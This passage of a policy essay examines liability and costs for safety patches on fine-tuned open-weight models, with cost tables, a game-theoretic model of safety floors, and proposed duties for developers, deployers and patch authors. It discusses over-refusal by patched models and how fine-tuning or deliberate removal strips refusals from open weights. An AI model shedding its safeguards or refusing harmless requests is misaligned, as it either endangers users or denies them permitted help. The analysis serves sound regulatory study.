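The bill applies only to frontier models, and its definition is surprisingly unclear. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure that the draft leaves in brackets for each state to settle. A small model is nowhere near this. The European Commission's example of a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens works out at

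6 × (1.7 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ operations,

or about 270 times less.

But a company also counts if it "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model, and the definition of a frontier model has no compute threshold. The model must be able to perform tasks in at least two areas, such as language and reasoning, and be capable of causing death, serious injury or similar harm if it operated without meaningful human control.

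A lawyer for the user could argue that a chatbot whose advice put someone in hospital meets this test. The base developer would reply that the bill's findings describe models of "unprecedented capability" from a small number of developers, and that an ordinary chatbot hardly fits that description. The developer's argument seems better, but the text is ambiguous. If the user's argument succeeded, the benefits company might also be a frontier developer, since it maintains and controls its own copy of the model.

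The bill also excludes models designed and deployed only for a single, well-defined task in a constrained setting. The benefits company might claim this exclusion, but a chatbot that gives out medication schedules is evidently not limited to explaining benefits.

| Party | Current law | AI LEAD Act | Model bill, if it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Possible component supplier, though the original model declined to give the schedule | Developer, with the same difficulty in proving a defect at release | Manufacturer, because routine fine-tuning doesn't shift that role |
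| Fine-tuner | Possibly negligent, but hard to find | Developer, though the company may have to pay in its place | Jointly liable as a deployer, even as a hobbyist, if the fine-tuning helped cause the harm |
| Research group | Liable mainly if it was careless or made false claims | Possibly the developer of the adapter | Possibly a deployer, since it used the base model to make the adapter, but liable only if its conduct helped cause the harm |
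| Benefits company | Probably negligent; product liability is less certain | Developer of the chatbot | Jointly liable as deployer, and perhaps as a developer |

If the user had lost only money, for example by missing a deadline, she would have a harder case under current law. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence and product liability cases. The model bill doesn't define harm, so it would probably leave that problem to each state's existing law. The AI LEAD Act explicitly covers financial injury, so it would give her a claim she doesn't have even under Europe's new Product Liability Directive.

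## What do patching and testing cost, and who has a reason to pay?

In both Europe and the United States, the case against the benefits company depends heavily on a test it didn't run. An automated version of that test would probably have cost a few dollars in processor time, and having people read the answers would have cost a few thousand. The patch itself costs only cents to make. Most of the cost of safety patching is therefore in testing whether the patch works, and the companies best placed to pay for that testing don't always have a reason to.

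### Making a patch

Han and Takahashi found the safety direction for a model of one to two billion parameters in one to two minutes, including loading time. They used a single V100, a processor NVIDIA introduced in 2017. The job is quick because the model only processes about 6,000 prompts, without generating any answers.

Rental prices for processors differ between providers and change often, so suppose that a company pays a round $2 an hour. At that rate, the direction costs between 3 and 7 cents. To compare other work on a larger model, suppose also that the processor carries out 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a dollar buys 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. For a model with 8 billion parameters, reading 6,000 prompts of 200 tokens each takes

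2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁶ operations,

which costs about 11 cents.

A LoRA fine-tune costs more because every training example has to pass forwards and backwards through the whole model. This takes about four operations per parameter per token, compared with about six for training that updates all the weights.

| Work on an 8-billion-parameter model | Assumed amount | Processor cost | How often |
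|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an SDA direction | 6,000 prompts | $0.11 | Once for each base model |
| LoRA fine-tune | 10,000 examples, three passes | $1.07 | Once for each fine-tune |
| Repeated safety training | 100,000 examples, three passes | $16 | Once for each fine-tune |
| Guard model of the same size | 1 million requests and their answers | $44 | As long as the service runs |
| Automated test of a patch | 5,000 prompts, with and without the patch | $3 | For each fine-tune, and after later changes |

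These illustrative amounts assume 200 tokens for each prompt or training example and 500 for each request and answer the guard reads. They also assume the processor is never idle, so real bills would be higher.

The $16 for repeating the safety training covers only processor time, which is the smallest part of the cost. Paying people $50 an hour to spend one minute checking each of the 100,000 examples would cost about $83,000. A deployer also usually doesn't have the base developer's examples. Han and Takahashi add that full retraining can delay a release, and that the fine-tuner may not have disclosed how they trained the model. Without that information, a deployer could easily damage the skill it chose the fine-tuned model for.

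Spending more on a patch doesn't necessarily improve it. Two of the six versions of SDA are much more expensive to prepare because the base model first answers the prompts and three AI judges then label its answers. The better of these two raised the small Llama models' mean score by 2.5 points, compared with 2.3 for the version that Han and Takahashi feature most. On the small Qwen models, it raised the mean score by 2.0 points, while the featured version raised it by 2.8.

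SDA's low cost also depends on using the same patch for a whole family of models. Han and Takahashi expect that adjusting the patch for each fine-tune would improve some of the results. They chose not to adjust it because someone would have to do that work for every model.

### Running a guard

An SDA patch costs nothing extra to run once a deployer has added it to the weights, because the matrices stay the same size. A guard model does add to running costs, because it has to read every request and usually every answer. For a service as busy as Airbnb's assistant, which handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, the guard in the table would use about $1,300 of processor time a year.

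A small company could pay much more per request. If the benefits website gets 1,000 questions a day, the guard needs about $16 of processor time a year. But renting a processor all year would cost $17,520, almost all of it for idle time. Paying a provider per request or sharing a processor with other services would cost less. Guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict also cost more than ones that return a single label.

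False alarms can easily cost a company more than running the guard. A guard with a 16% false-alarm rate blocks about 1,600 of every 10,000 harmless requests. If one in ten of those blocks leads to a phone call that costs the company $5, the company spends $800 on calls and 44 cents on running the guard.

### Testing a patch

The SDA study used far more computing to evaluate the patch than to make it. Han and Takahashi had three AI judges each label 275,966 answers, producing about 828,000 labels. If each judge read 600 tokens per answer, the labeling would cost about $72 at the assumed rate, more than 1,000 times the cost of finding one direction for a small model.

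That comparison exaggerates the work an ordinary deployer would have to do, since the study covered several versions of the patch and many models. A deployer testing one patch on one fine-tune could use about 5,000 prompts, roughly the number that Han and Takahashi set aside for scoring. The model would answer each prompt once with the patch and once without it, for a total of 10,000 answers. If each answer had 300 tokens and the same three judges labelled them all, the test would cost about $3, nearly 30 times as much as finding the direction. Judging accounts for about 85% of this, mainly because the largest judge has 27 billion parameters. The true ratio is probably higher, since models write answers more slowly than they read prompts.

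Three dollars is still very little, so the cost of processor time is a poor excuse for not testing. But the labels may not be good enough. In one of Han and Takahashi's examples, most of the judges labelled an answer from Vikhr-Instruct as harmful, even though it began by refusing to help. In another, a different model began by declining both before and after patching, but its label changed from refusal to acceptance. The labels aren't necessarily wrong, because the rest of an answer can contradict its opening, but a person would have to read the full text to check.

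The number of answers that people need to read depends on how small a difference the deployer wants to detect. Suppose a model refuses a share p₁ of harmful requests before the patch and p₂ afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, a deployer needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

prompts for each version of the model. An improvement from 50.9% to 59.3%, the average SDA achieved on the small Llama models, needs about 550 prompts. A change from 50% to 52% needs about 9,800. Giving both versions the same prompts usually reduces these numbers, because it removes the variation between easy and hard requests.

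With 550 prompts, there are 1,100 answers to read. If two people each spend two minutes on every answer, at $50 an hour, the deployer pays about $3,700, more than 30,000 times the cost of finding the direction. For a medical or financial product, the readers would need to know the subject and would charge more. The deployer also has to count unnecessary refusals, which requires a separate set of harmless prompts.

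Proving that a patch works costs far more than making it. Airbnb would barely notice that expense, but it could easily discourage a hobbyist who publishes fine-tunes or a small company whose model was free.

### Who could share the cost of testing?

Deployers don't need to repeat every test that others have done. If 50 companies use the same fine-tune with the same patch, one could pay $3,700 for human ratings and publish the results, or each could contribute $74. But each company would benefit from letting another pay, and companies that download files from a public site may not know that the others exist.

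A hosting platform could avoid this problem by testing models centrally. Han and Takahashi counted 3,353 derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B. Running the automated test on all of them would cost about $10,000, which a large platform could afford, but adding human ratings would bring the total to more than $12 million. It would make sense to test every model automatically and have people check only the most popular ones and any with suspicious scores.

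The patch author could contribute test results for a sample of fine-tunes, and the base developer could publish the original model's answers so others don't have to generate and rate them again. But neither could test what depends on the finished product, such as the effect of the deployer's system prompt. The benefits company would still have had to pay for its own test questions about late payments and medicines.

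### A game between a developer and a specialist

A company may also spend less on safety because it expects another company to do the work. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* to study how a legal requirement for one company affects what another spends.

Their game has a developer, who builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, who adapts it for a particular market. The specialist does the work of both the fine-tuner and the deployer. In the simplest version, the only quality that matters is safety, measured as a single number. The developer raises safety from zero to β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. Customers pay r for each unit of final safety, and the developer receives a share δ of this revenue. The two payoffs are

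Developer: U₀ = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: U₁ = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each company. Because the investments are squared, each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. Before either company invests, a regulator can set a minimum safety level, or floor, of θ₀ for the developer and θ₁ for the specialist.

The specialist moves last, so its choice is easier to calculate. An extra unit of safety earns it (1 − δ)r and costs it 2c₁(β₁ − β₀). It stops investing when these are equal, unless the floor requires more. Its best response is therefore

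β₁ = max[θ₁, β₀ + (1 − δ)r/(2c₁)].

If the floor is so high that the specialist would lose money, it withdraws, and both companies earn nothing. This happens when β₀ is less than θ₁ − √((1 − δ)rθ₁/c₁).

The developer can predict all this before it invests. It compares two options:

- Invest as it would without rules, so β₀ = δr/(2c₀).
- Invest as little as possible while keeping the specialist in the market, so β₀ = max[θ₀, θ₁ − √((1 − δ)rθ₁/c₁)].

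The developer chooses whichever feasible option pays more, or withdraws if both would lose money.

### A worked example

Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, so δ is 0.5. Without rules, the developer invests 0.5/2 = 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each company earns

0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose that the regulator sets a floor of 0.38 for the specialist alone. The companies already exceed this, so it seems harmless. If the developer still invests 0.25, it earns 0.1875 as before. But if it invests nothing, the specialist would like to stop at 0.25 and has to continue to 0.38. The developer then earns

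0.5 × 0.38 − 0² = 0.19,

slightly more than before. The specialist earns 0.5 × 0.38 − 0.38² = 0.0456, which is much less than before but better than withdrawing. So the developer invests nothing, and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.38. The specialist invests 0.13 more than it did without the rule, while the developer invests 0.25 less.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026), Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but doesn't regulate their suppliers. The suppliers can relax their own checks because they know the restaurants must inspect the ingredients.

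Next, suppose that the regulator sets a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1.0 for the specialist. Each company invests 0.5, final safety is 1.0, and each earns

0.5 × 1.0 − 0.5² = 0.25.

Both companies earn more than they did without rules, and the product is twice as safe. An informal promise wouldn't have been enough to achieve this. Once the developer had invested 0.5, the specialist could have added just 0.25, bringing final safety to 0.75. The specialist would then have earned 0.3125 and the developer only 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it wouldn't have invested 0.5. With both floors in place, each company can rely on the other's investment.

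| Rule | Developer invests | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.0456 |
| Floor of 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.40 for the developer | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.2625 |
| Floors of 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

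A high safety floor for the specialist alone improves safety (third row), but nearly all the benefit goes to the developer. The developer invests just enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing, which leaves the specialist with no profit.

Letting the companies renegotiate their shares wouldn't prevent the problem. In an example from Laufer and colleagues, the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.49 for the specialist, and the companies then choose the split that maximises their combined earnings. The developer's share rises from 50% to 87.75%, the specialist's profit falls to zero, and safety drops slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49.

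### Which rules backfire?

Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, there is always some weak floor for the specialist that reduces safety, as long as both companies receive part of the revenue. A floor is weak if it is no higher than the safety level the companies would have reached without it.

Most weak floors in the worked example do no damage, and only those between 0.375 and 0.50 backfire. A developer that invests nothing gets a payoff of 0.5θ₁, where θ₁ is the floor. This exceeds 0.1875 only when the floor is above 0.375, so a floor of 0.20 changes nothing.

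The range of floors that backfire depends on the developer's share of revenue, δ. If the constants are still 1 and δ is no more than 0.5, floors between 0.5 − δ/4 and 0.5 backfire. With a share of 10%, the range is only 0.475 to 0.5, so the rule can reduce safety by at most 0.025. A developer that earns little from the final product also saves little by relying on the specialist.

PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published the study on 20 July 2026. Yildirim (2026) reported it the next day under the headline *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*. The headline is too broad, because many weak rules have no effect in the game. Regulating both companies can still reduce safety. In the worked example, a floor of 0.05 for the developer and 0.45 for the specialist would reduce safety to 0.45, because the developer would still invest far less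 than it does without rules.

### When performance matters too

In a fuller version of the game, each company also chooses how much to spend on performance, which makes the product more useful. Laufer and colleagues focus on this version in a June 2025 revision of their study and show that backfiring still occurs in a wide range of cases. It can't occur if the unregulated market rewards only performance, because safety is then already zero and can't fall further.

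The result also depends on whether improving safety makes performance more expensive. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor backfires if, for each company,

k < min[√(ab), as/p, bp/s].

Here a and b are the company's costs of improving performance and safety, p and s are what customers pay for each, and k measures how much working on one raises the cost of the other. If a, b, p and s are all 1, the proof covers every case where k is below 1. If customers pay ten times as much for performance as for safety, k has to be below 0.1 for the proof to apply.

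Safety patches often make models refuse harmless requests. In a market where customers care mostly about performance, the conflict between safety and performance could therefore be too strong for the proof to apply. Backfiring might still happen, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

### Does the game fit open-weight models?

In the game, the developer earns more when the specialist's product is safer. That assumption is plausible for a hosted model whose developer charges for every request. But Airbnb and DoorDash paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they downloaded, and the benefits company paid nothing for its model, fine-tune or patch.

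If the developer receives no share of the revenue, δ is zero and the formula gives β₀ = 0/(2c₀) = 0. The developer invests nothing in safety even without rules, so a rule for deployers can't make it invest less. The theorem requires a share greater than zero, so it doesn't apply here.

With the other constants at 1, the specialist keeps all the revenue and raises safety to 0.50 on its own. A safety floor of 0.38 for the specialist therefore has no effect. A floor of 0.60 raises safety to that level and reduces the specialist's earnings only from 0.25 to 0.24. Regulating deployers alone thus works much better here than when the companies share revenue.

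Regulating only the developer works much worse. In the game, any floor above zero costs the developer money and earns it nothing, so it doesn't release the model. This is an extreme version of the familiar objection that strict rules for base developers would end free releases.

But real developers invest in the safety of models they give away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Meta with Muse Spark Open, so they must have reasons other than a share of revenue. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for most of the Chinese models it examined. Their developers may have weaker reasons to invest in safety, or may test their models without publishing the results.

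### Other reasons for a developer to invest

Reputation could give a developer a stake in products it doesn't earn money from. If newspapers name the base model whenever a chatbot harms somebody, the developer loses when deployers do badly. In the game, this works much like a share of revenue, so a weak floor for deployers could backfire again, though the effect would be small if the stake were small. Reputation also depends on people knowing which model a product uses, and Cursor's customers at first didn't.

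Suppose instead that a developer earns nothing from downloads but charges customers to use the same model on its own servers. If those customers pay h for each unit of the developer's safety investment β₀, it earns hβ₀ − β₀², which is highest when β₀ is h/2. A regulator's floor for other companies doesn't change that, so it gives the developer no reason to invest less.

However, hosting customers might be paying for safeguards that downloaders don't get. DeepSeek's server guardrails, for example, don't come with its weights. A developer could improve the guard model on its hosted service and leave the refusals in the released weights as fragile as before. Hosting income benefits downloaders only if the developer builds some of the safety into the weights.

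A company might also release a free model to attract buyers for a later paid one. This would encourage it to make the free model popular, but not necessarily safe. Deployers can easily compare free models on speed and accuracy, but measuring how well refusals survive fine-tuning takes much more work. A developer that hopes to sell to banks or hospitals might still invest in safety, because those customers are more likely to ask for evidence of it.

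All these motives are plausible, but it is hard to say how strong they are. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires very large products to display the model's name, which suggests that the company values recognition. But the licence terms don't show how much Moonshot would spend to prevent a stranger's fine-tune from giving bad medical advice.

### Do customers pay for safety?

The history of car safety gives some reason to doubt the simplest game's assumption that revenue increases with every unit of safety. According to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 as part of a safety campaign, but gained no competitive advantage. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that his colleague Robert McNamara "is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars". One old example can't settle how people buy AI products, but car buyers could at least see seat belts,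 while someone using the benefits chatbot can't tell whether it has a working safety patch.

If a patch makes a chatbot decline ordinary questions, some customers will complain or leave, while the people it protected from a harmful answer won't know they benefited. A deployer that judges the patch by customer satisfaction could conclude that it made the product worse.

In the game, companies would not voluntarily invest in safety if customers paid nothing for it. A safety floor couldn't make the product less safe, but companies would have to fund compliance from what customers pay for performance. A company with thin profits might withdraw.

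Liability can give companies a financial reason to test patches even when their customers offer none. Suppose an untested patch has a 1% chance of causing an injury that costs a deployer $500,000. The expected loss is $5,000, so a $3,700 test would pay for itself only if it prevented more than 74% of such injuries. A deployer has less reason to test if it could go bankrupt before paying the full claim, or if it expects the user never to discover what went wrong.

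### What the game leaves out

In the game, the specialist can only maintain or improve safety, but real fine-tuning can also reduce it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and leave the interaction with open weights to later research.

A small change to the game illustrates why this matters. Suppose fine-tuning destroys 40% of the developer's safety investment before the specialist adds its own. With an equal revenue split and all constants at 1, the developer now invests

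β₀ = (0.5 × 0.6)/2 = 0.15

instead of 0.25, because less of its work reaches the customer. Only 0.09 survives fine-tuning. The specialist adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.34 instead of 0.50. This also gives the developer a reason to make refusals more durable, provided that it earns something from the finished product.

The game also has only one developer and, in most of the mathematics, one specialist. Real developers compete, and a deployer can switch to a different free model if a rule makes one expensive. Laufer and colleagues cite an extension by Xu and colleagues, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2024), in which specialists compete and enter the market over time. Xu and colleagues found that openness can backfire in that setting. Their result isn't about safety floors, so it doesn't show that a weak floor would backfire for open-weight models.

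The game also leaves out independent patch authors. A research group that gives away an adapter receives no revenue, so under the same formulas it would invest nothing. Researchers may have other motives, such as publications, grants or a wish to prevent harm, but these are stronger reasons to make a patch than to maintain it for years or test it on thousands of strangers' models.

Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't measure any existing law. It also depends on a regulator being able to measure safety well enough to enforce a floor. That is hard to do for safety patches, since changing the AI judge turned one of SDA's average gains into a loss. A regulator using such judges might not be able to tell whether a product had reached 0.38 or 0.50.

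The payoffs also leave out the cost of proving compliance. Under the floor of 0.38, the specialist earns 0.0456. If testing cost it 0.05, it would lose money and withdraw, unless the developer paid part of that cost or invested slightly more in safety.

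## How should the duties be divided?

A game-theoretic model can predict how companies will respond to a safety floor, but not which duties would be fair. Most writers on open-weight models accept that several parties should have duties, but they disagree about how much responsibility a base developer keeps after releasing the weights and how much of the safety work only a deployer can do. They say little about patch authors.

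### Responsibility and control

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party should be responsible for the choices it controls. Model creators would have duties about testing and release, distributors about a file's origin and integrity, and product builders about permissions and deployment. Users would be responsible for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where cars must meet legal standards, drivers must pass a test and, in many US states, a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

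This view is attractive partly because it gives no one a duty they can't carry out. A base developer can't install a fix on a stranger's server, so a duty to do that would only discourage it from releasing weights. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, similarly wants obligations to reflect each party's "actual knowledge and control".

Both tests need some care, because a party can choose to have less of what they measure. A base developer gives up much of its control when it releases the weights. If its responsibility shrank equally, the developer would be less responsible because it had made its model harder to correct. Buytaert mostly avoids this problem by treating the release itself as a choice the developer controls.

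Duties are harder to assign based on what each party knows. The benefits company never checked its adapter, so it didn't know the adapter had failed. A rule based only on actual knowledge would reward the company for not checking. The rule should also cover what a party could have found out with reasonable effort.

### California's compromises

California has recently had to put these ideas into legislation. Its Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 makes operating system providers ask for a user's age and pass an age range to apps. That works for Apple or Microsoft, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, some of which have no central user accounts. Slater says legislators responded with AB 1856, which excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. CyberInsider (2026) reported that both chambers passed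 the bill in August with no votes against it and that it then needed the governor's signature.

An exemption based on the licence would be a poor model for safety patches, though it is simple. A large company with hundreds of safety researchers could escape its duties by choosing an open licence, even though it could easily carry them out.

SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026, offers a better model. It covers hidden labels that identify AI-generated images, video and audio, not safety patches, but the problem is similar because somebody downstream can remove the labels a developer adds.

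An earlier draft would have required developers to terminate the licence of anyone they knew had done this. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and one other organisation objected that open-source licences are irrevocable and that the law already applied directly to people who modify and deploy a system. Kühn (2026) replied in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* that permissive licences let distributors add terms and that the GPL, a well-known open-source licence, already ends for anyone who breaks it. WITNESS (2026), which works to preserve trustworthy video evidence, supported termination because a developer's compliance protects nobody once a licensee has removed the labels.

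If a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has broken the rules, the final text, as CalMatters (2026) reproduces it, gives the developer 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A licensee that receives a notice must fix the system or stop using it, and report back within 96 hours. If it doesn't, the developer must tell the state's attorney general. The developer has no duty to monitor its licensees.

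A similar procedure would suit safety patches better than automatic termination. A company whose patch has failed by accident usually wants to know, and a notice lets it fix the problem without shutting down its service. But someone upstream first has to learn about the failure and know whom to contact. In the benefits case, neither the base developer nor the research group knew the company existed.

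### What does the base developer still owe?

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a developer should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not it releases the weights. MacCarthy treats releasing them as a separate business decision that doesn't reduce the developer's responsibility. The argument is part of a criticism of the US government's voluntary safety review of AI models, which apparently leaves out open-weight ones.

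A common objection is that requiring safeguards on open models has little point, because anyone can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, for example by fine-tuning the models, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. The comparison is a little generous to open models, because the operator of a closed model may notice the attempt and cut off the customer. But the objection doesn't apply to companies like the one in the benefits case, which wanted the refusals to work.

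The original model's refusal to give the tablet schedule might not be enough to meet MacCarthy's standard. Developers can foresee the risk because they know that people will fine-tune an open model on harmless data and that this can weaken its refusals. A developer could fine-tune its model on ten ordinary datasets, three times each, and publish how many refusals survived. At the processor prices assumed earlier, the 30 fine-tunes of an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $32, and automated testing would cost at most another $90. The results wouldn't guarantee that refusals would survive training on a deployer's own dataset, but deployers would know if they were starting from a fragile model.

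*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why the law tends not to go much further. Liability usually depends on foreseeability, and the maker of a general-purpose technology can't foresee most of its uses. Telephone makers, for example, aren't liable for crimes that people organise by phone. Wang and colleagues still oppose exempting base developers, because they control what they release and greatly influence everyone who builds on it.

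They also see a practical problem with treating a base model as a component. The legal rules for component suppliers assume that a court can tell the component from the finished product, but fine-tuning changes the model itself, and nobody can separate the result into its original parts.

This is less of a problem in the benefits case than it sounds, because comparing the original model with the fine-tune was enough to find where the refusal disappeared. But that comparison is only possible if somebody has kept every version, which is a good reason to require keeping them.

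### How much depends on the setting?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most questions about AI safety make sense only in a particular context. Their best example is a phishing email, which can look just like an ordinary one because the harmful part is the linked web page, which isn't part of the model's input. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, such as in email scanners.

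This seems to put most of the burden on the benefits company. However, the essay is mainly about misuse. It explicitly sets aside cases where people rely on flawed models for medical advice, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that studying the model makes sense there. The woman with the heart tablets wasn't misusing anything, and her question gave enough context for a safe answer, since she said what the medicine was for and why she wanted to take less of it. The original model declined to give her a schedule, so the model's own behaviour mattered. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, fits this case better because it argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

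The setting matters more when deciding what to test. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts general concerns about a model, such as whether it will explain how to make a bomb, with traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that setting includes the road layout and the weather. The benefits chatbot's setting includes people whose payments are late.

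Wang and colleagues therefore want regulation to target uses and their consequences. They would rely on technical measures such as computing power only for severe risks that rules about uses can't practically address. The benefits chatbot would then fall under rules about the service it provides, however little computing went into the fine-tune.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers, too, have a moral duty to bear some of the burden of harmful uses because they profit from the beneficial ones, though both say the law has no way to enforce this. The argument is weaker for a hobbyist who earns nothing from a fine-tune. Narayanan and Kapoor would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That would include the benefits company, which runs its own copy.

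### Duties for both developers and deployers

Laufer, one of the researchers behind the game, argues in Fast Company Middle East that both a model's developer and the company that adapts it should have carefully calibrated duties. He thinks it is a mistake to look for the single company best placed to prevent harm. In his example, a medical software company adapts a general-purpose model to summarise doctors' notes. The developer can do general safety tests but can't anticipate every clinical use. The software company can check the summaries with clinicians but can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the original model.

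The game supports this mainly when the developer gets a share of the deployer's revenue, which is not the case for most free downloads. But the medical example doesn't depend on the game, because two tests that catch different failures are both worth running no matter who earns the money.

It would be hard to decide how strict the duties should be, since Laufer's piece doesn't settle on liability, audits or taxes, and regulators can't reliably measure safety as a single number. For now, it seems more practical to require specific actions, such as a fine-tuning test by the base developer and a before-and-after test by the deployer.

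The positions mostly agree about the benefits company but not about the others:

| Position | Base developer | Fine-tuner and research group | Benefits company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility follows control | Answers for its testing and release, but not for the later combination | Each answers for its own file and its claims about it | Answers for launching an untested combination |
| Developers must reduce foreseeable risks | Should have tested whether its refusals survive harmless fine-tuning | The fine-tuner should arguably have checked for lost refusals | Also has to reduce the risks of its own product |
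| Safety depends on the setting | Has a smaller role, though its model's behaviour still matters | Had little reason to know about the benefits website | Has the main duty, because it knew who would use the chatbot |
| Duties for both developers and deployers | Tests and documents the model for general use | Largely left out | Tests the chatbot for its particular use |

The position based on foreseeable risk puts the most responsibility on the base developer. It seems right to expect the developer to test for a well-known weakness when the test takes little effort, but it would be unfair to blame the developer for every fine-tune that later fails.

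### The options for governments

Williams and colleagues consider how governments could act on views like these. If governments regulated downstream developers directly, an authority could intervene against a dangerous modification, and well-meaning companies would know what to do. But there are thousands of downstream developers, many of them small, and some would leave the market or ignore the rules.

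Governments could instead require base developers to limit the risks of later modifications, for example by testing likely modifications or leaving a safety margin. This rule would apply to far fewer companies. However, Williams and colleagues admit that many such measures are impractical for open models, and that the authority might have no power over the company that made the dangerous change.

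Another option is to issue voluntary guidance or clarify how existing liability law applies. This avoids a large new set of rules, but small developers may not follow the guidance, and an injured person may struggle to prove that a developer was careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for both base and downstream developers. If governments regulate base developers, those rules should cover the risks of later modifications. Governments should then watch for harm before deciding whether to regulate downstream developers too. They recommend waiting mainly because badly targeted rules could do a lot of damage to a large and useful industry. In 2025, they also found verifiable examples of harm "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused an injury.

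Guidance alone might have helped in the benefits case. Williams and colleagues would advise a company that suspects a modification has increased risk to assess the risk, and to launch only if it can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The benefits company's engineers knew that fine-tuning could weaken refusals, so this advice applied to the company. Courts might also consider government guidance when deciding what counts as reasonable care, which would give companies a reason to follow it.

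If voluntary measures failed, Williams and colleagues would regulate only downstream developers who modify a model that the law already regulates. The rules would apply only if the developer knew it was significantly altering the model's safeguards, or had another reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. The developer would then have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or had been dealt with. The benefits company would probably be exempt if its base model was small.

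For a larger model, the word "altered" could cause trouble, because attaching a safety adapter deliberately alters the safeguards. Williams and colleagues evidently mean people who disable or get around safeguards, so a law based on their proposal should say "weakened" instead.

### What should a patch author disclose?

The principle that responsibility follows control also applies to patch authors, because they decide how the patch works, which models to test and how to describe the results. The research group's download page did not warn deployers about untested models, and they need more than such a warning.

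A more useful page would name the exact models tested and give the result for each one, including failures. It would report how many harmless requests the patched models refused and how their general ability changed. It would also give the patch's strength, the system prompt and how the group judged the answers, which can all affect the results. Most importantly, it would include the test prompts so that deployers could check the patch on their own models.

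Giving a patch away should reduce some of the author's duties, but not the duty to describe it accurately. An author who has already run the tests can report them with little extra work, and a false claim on a free download page can mislead a deployer as badly as one in an advertisement. Continued support costs money every year, so it would be unreasonable to expect a research group to keep testing new fine-tunes for people who pay nothing. A law that required this would probably lead to fewer free patches. A company that sells a patch can include this work in the price, and should offer to test the patch on the customer's own model.

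Even an honestly described free patch can do harm by giving a deployer false confidence. The benefits company might have added a guard model if it hadn't found the adapter. This risk is a good reason to display the warning prominently, but not to treat a small research group like a manufacturer. Slater mentions that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards". A similar category could suit an organisation whose free adapter many companies rely on.

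### Versions, withdrawals and failure reports

Patch authors could borrow some procedures from open-source software. Buytaert explains that when somebody privately reports a security flaw in Drupal, the project's security team keeps the report private while it prepares a fix. The team then releases the fix and publishes an advisory telling website owners to upgrade.

This kind of secrecy makes sense for a jailbreak that defeats a safety patch, because publishing it early would help attackers. It makes much less sense when an adapter doesn't work on some fine-tunes. In the benefits case there was no attacker, and users would have been better off if the company had known at once. An author who learns of a failure like that should warn people immediately, even without a fix.

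An author can't recall a patch that people have already downloaded, but can mark it as withdrawn and explain why. The explanation should stay online, because if the author quietly deletes the page, a company still using the patch may never learn about the problem.

A deployer should record which versions of the base model, fine-tune, patch, system prompt and guard it is running, so that it can tell whether these warnings apply. It should repeat at least the automated test when any of these components changes.

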